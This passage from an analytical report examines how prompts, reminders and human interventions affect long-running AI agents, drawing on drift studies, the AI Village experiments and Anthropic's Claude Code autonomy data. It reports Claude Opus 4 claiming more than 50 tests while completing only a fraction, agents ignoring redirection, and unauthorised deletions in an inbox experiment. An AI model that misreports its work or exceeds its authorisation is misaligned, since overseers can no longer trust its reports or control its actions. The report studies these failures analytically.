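| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84 | 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86 | 3.38 (+18%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69 | 3.42 (+27%) |

The ratings are the better evidence, because a model can pursue the customer's goal in words that GPT-4.1 would not use. A gain of about half a point or more on a five-point scale is useful, given that it took only two short messages. The result is also consistent with the inbox experiment described earlier, where repeating the user's constraint reduced unauthorised deletions.

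Dongre and colleagues go further and claim that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders lower. They fit the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

and take $-a/b$, the point where the expected change is zero, as the stable level. For LLaMA 3.1 8B it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, but for the 70B model it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The paper nevertheless describes the downward shift as consistent.

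The fitted $b$ for the 70B model is very close to −1 in both conditions. If $b = -1$, the equation reduces to $D_{t+1} = a$, so the divergence at one turn has no effect on the next. In that case, drift was not accumulating in these conversations, and a reminder had no build-up to reverse. The estimates seem to come from the study's rewriting task, which lasted eight turns. Drift may not accumulate in an exchange that short, but an agent can drift over hundreds of actions and several compactions. Two tables in the paper also give different values for the 8B model's divergence without reminders, 5.83 and 0.42, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

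The study supports reminders as an easy way to improve short conversations. It doesn't show how often a working agent needs them, or whether the agent starts to ignore them after seeing many of them.

### Prompts without a task

A prompt can also keep an agent running when the agent has no goal. In Szeider's experiment, the harness restarted the agent whenever it finished and gave it its last message as a note to itself, which amounts to an automatic "continue". None of the 18 runs became idle over ten cycles. In seven runs the agents produced planned projects, in four they ran experiments on their own behaviour, and in seven they philosophised about their own nature.

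The o3 agent that designed an algorithm based on ant trails also wrote a test program it could not run, then looked for bugs by imagining the run. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that its next action would be to message the operator, but it opened its notes instead. It then designed a new experiment to account for the failed prediction. The prompts kept these agents busy, but the models chose what to work on.

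A little feedback could change that choice. One Claude Opus 4.1 agent linked its own situation to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. When the operator questioned the link, the agent conceded that it had preferred elegance to rigour and moved on to scientific theories. The harness could also warn an agent that its reflections were becoming repetitive, but it rarely did in ten cycles. A run of several days would better test whether such warnings work.

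In a less controlled version of this experiment, four agents in the AI Village worked without supervision for two days in May 2025, after their first fundraiser. They were told only to review that goal and look ahead to the next. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, a machine-written summary, reports that they spent nearly an hour telling each other that a shared spreadsheet would not open, posting an estimated 30 versions of the same error. They then wrote a six-section final report and planned a project called "One-Million-Reach", with folders, a task sheet and a kickoff agenda.

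The agents couldn't open a new folder either, and they posted more than 50 further messages about it. On the second day, o3 sent a helpdesk its fourth request for assistance and checked for a reply every ten minutes, but none came. The agents solved some problems on their own. o3 gave two of the others access to a spreadsheet by adding them as editors, and Gemini sent its ideas through the chat when it couldn't open the files. But nearly everything they made was a record or a plan, and according to AI Digest's timeline, they were planning a different project within days.

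### When the organisers stepped in

The Village's staff have interrupted unproductive work several times, with very different results.

| Period | What the agents were doing | What the staff told them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Writing documents about a benchmark for two weeks | Test yourselves on it | Claude Opus 4 reported more than 50 tests, and o3 spent days on a spreadsheet's version history |
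| September 2025 | Recording supposed bugs during a debating contest | Focus on the debates (repeatedly) | They kept recording bugs |
| December 2025 | Recording supposed bugs in a free-choice week | Most of these are your own mistakes | The two Gemini agents dropped their catalogues |

The first case was less successful than it appears, because Claude Opus 4 had completed only a fraction of the tests it claimed, according to AI Village's review of 2025. The instruction moved the agent from writing documents to reporting results, but it changed the work itself much less. A verifier's count of completed tests would have shown the difference immediately.

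In the clearest case, from December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had built a taxonomy of obstacles, including an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". About seven hours into a 20-hour week, a staff member wrote that unexpected behaviour almost always came from a wrong input, and that these two agents were especially prone to misreading their mistakes. According to AI Digest's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that its whole project rested on misinterpretations and abandoned it.

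According to that summary, the agents then turned to useful tools, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had already built a dashboard on the first day, before the correction. The correction ended one form of bookkeeping but did not make the agents productive. Some of their later work was still about themselves. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a guide with laws such as "The environment is stable. We are clumsy", and the group completed an 11,000-word protocol for managing memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of the remaining week trying to receive the status board file.

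The December message may have worked better than the September one because it explained the error. An agent that believes its computer is broken can agree to focus on debating and still think the bugs need recording. If it accepts that it misclicked, it has no bugs left to record. Three episodes can't establish that the explanation made the difference, since the models had also changed. But this reading fits o3's relapse in the games contest, where the staff told it to follow the goal without correcting its belief in the missing spreadsheet.

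### Nudges between agents

AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* recounts the week from 29 September 2025, when the staff asked the agents to help each other with recurring problems. Each agent described a habit and a message that might interrupt it. Soon afterwards, Grok 4 pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without effect. Claude Opus 4.1 told it to stop and click a button instead, and gave the coordinates. Within about three minutes Grok 4 had stopped and explained what it would do differently, but it repeated the pattern dozens of times over the following days.

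Gemini 2.5 Pro posted 11 messages in 17 minutes about waiting for GPT-5, and stopped after Claude Opus 4.1 asked what it could do right away. Later that week it stayed silent for more than 175 minutes, which the summary calls the week's most impressive achievement. The Village ran for three hours a day, so the silence lasted nearly a whole working day, and the summary doesn't mention anything the agent made in that time. The silence spared the other agents pointless messages, but it isn't evidence of progress on the goal.

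These nudges ended the current loop but did not reliably prevent the next one. The agents sensibly agreed to change method if the same action failed twice with the same result. A harness could apply that rule by counting identical actions, so another agent would not have to notice the loop.

The agents also spent some of the week on bookkeeping. They tried to compile a "Mutual-Aid Playbook", but corrupted it by editing it simultaneously, and lost and restored it several times. A staff member eventually asked them to talk in the chat instead. GPT-5 spent all five days on a personality test, although personality tests had been the previous week's goal.

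### Open chat and closed chat

Visitors also prompted the Village's agents until the staff closed the chat to them, and it is tempting to compare results before and after.

| | April–June 2025 | July–September 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors in the chat | Until partway through the store contest | No | No |
| Agents | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Hours per weekday | 2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| Some results | $1,984 for charity, 23 people at an event | 39 participants in an experiment | 98 subscribers to one blog in a week |

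The agents got results without visitors. The table doesn't show whether visitors made them more or less productive, because the models, goals and working hours also changed, and dollars, guests and subscribers have no common unit. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed throughout, is hard to compare over time because it accumulated memories and received new goals.

Agents still received outside prompts after the chat closed, because the staff assigned goals and stepped in when agents seemed to give up or ran into serious technical trouble. The $200 in store sales is also ambiguous because the staff list it among results with the chat closed, although the contest began with the chat open.

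The two halves of that contest would make a better comparison. Visitors lost access in the second half, while the goal, the agents and the daily hours stayed the same. Having shops already set up would favour the second half, but visitors also hurt the first half by misleading the agents with invented demand for squirrel-themed goods. Sales and working time for each half might show whether losing the visitors' advice mattered more than being free of their distractions.

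### How often people step in

Coding agents provide evidence on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive sessions of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

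Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If every turn had the same chance of an interruption, about 40% of new users' ten-turn sessions would contain at least one, compared with 61% of experienced users' sessions. The two groups may also give the agent different kinds of work, so experience may not be the only cause.

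The reasons people interrupt agents matter more here than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who had enough help to continue alone, and only 5% changed the requirements. People seem to interrupt mainly to tell the agent something it doesn't know, and an automatic "continue" message can't provide that information. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

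On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Some of these questions were probably unnecessary, but a harness that replies "continue" to every stop would leave the useful ones unanswered.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted only about 45 minutes, far less than a week-long assignment. The figures also leave out prompts that people send after a turn ends, so they understate how much outside direction the agents received.

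Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Results can therefore improve without more prompting. The models also improved over those months, so the figures don't show that fewer prompts caused the gain.

### What prompting costs

The first drawback is that prompting an agent takes the user's attention. Suppose someone types "keep going" every five minutes, and each interruption takes two minutes, including the time to get back to their own work. They lose 24 minutes of every hour. A command such as `/goal` saves nearly all of this time, but it also removes 12 chances an hour to notice that the agent is working on the wrong thing. The evaluator checks whether the agent has met the condition, so it may not detect a week of unnecessary work done before then.

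Prompts can also create work for its own sake. An agent that can't stop, or is told to keep acting, will find something to do, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 52 essays and PushBench's gated runs on work units. A prompt is less likely to do this if it lets the agent answer that nothing needs doing, as a heartbeat does, or that the goal is impossible.

Regular prompting also makes it hard to tell whether an agent can persist unaided. Take a job with 20 parts and an agent that has a 10% chance of stopping wrongly after each of the first 19. It will finish unaided with probability

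$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.14.$$

A second agent with a 1% chance of stopping would finish 83% of the time. If a harness sends "continue" after every wrong stop and both agents then resume correctly, both finish every job and get the same benchmark score. The user may not care about the difference if the work gets done. The difference matters when the harness fails overnight, when nobody can write a condition for it to check, or when someone cites the score as evidence of the model's persistence. Counting the prompts would distinguish the agents, since the first needs an average of 1.9 per job and the second needs 0.19.
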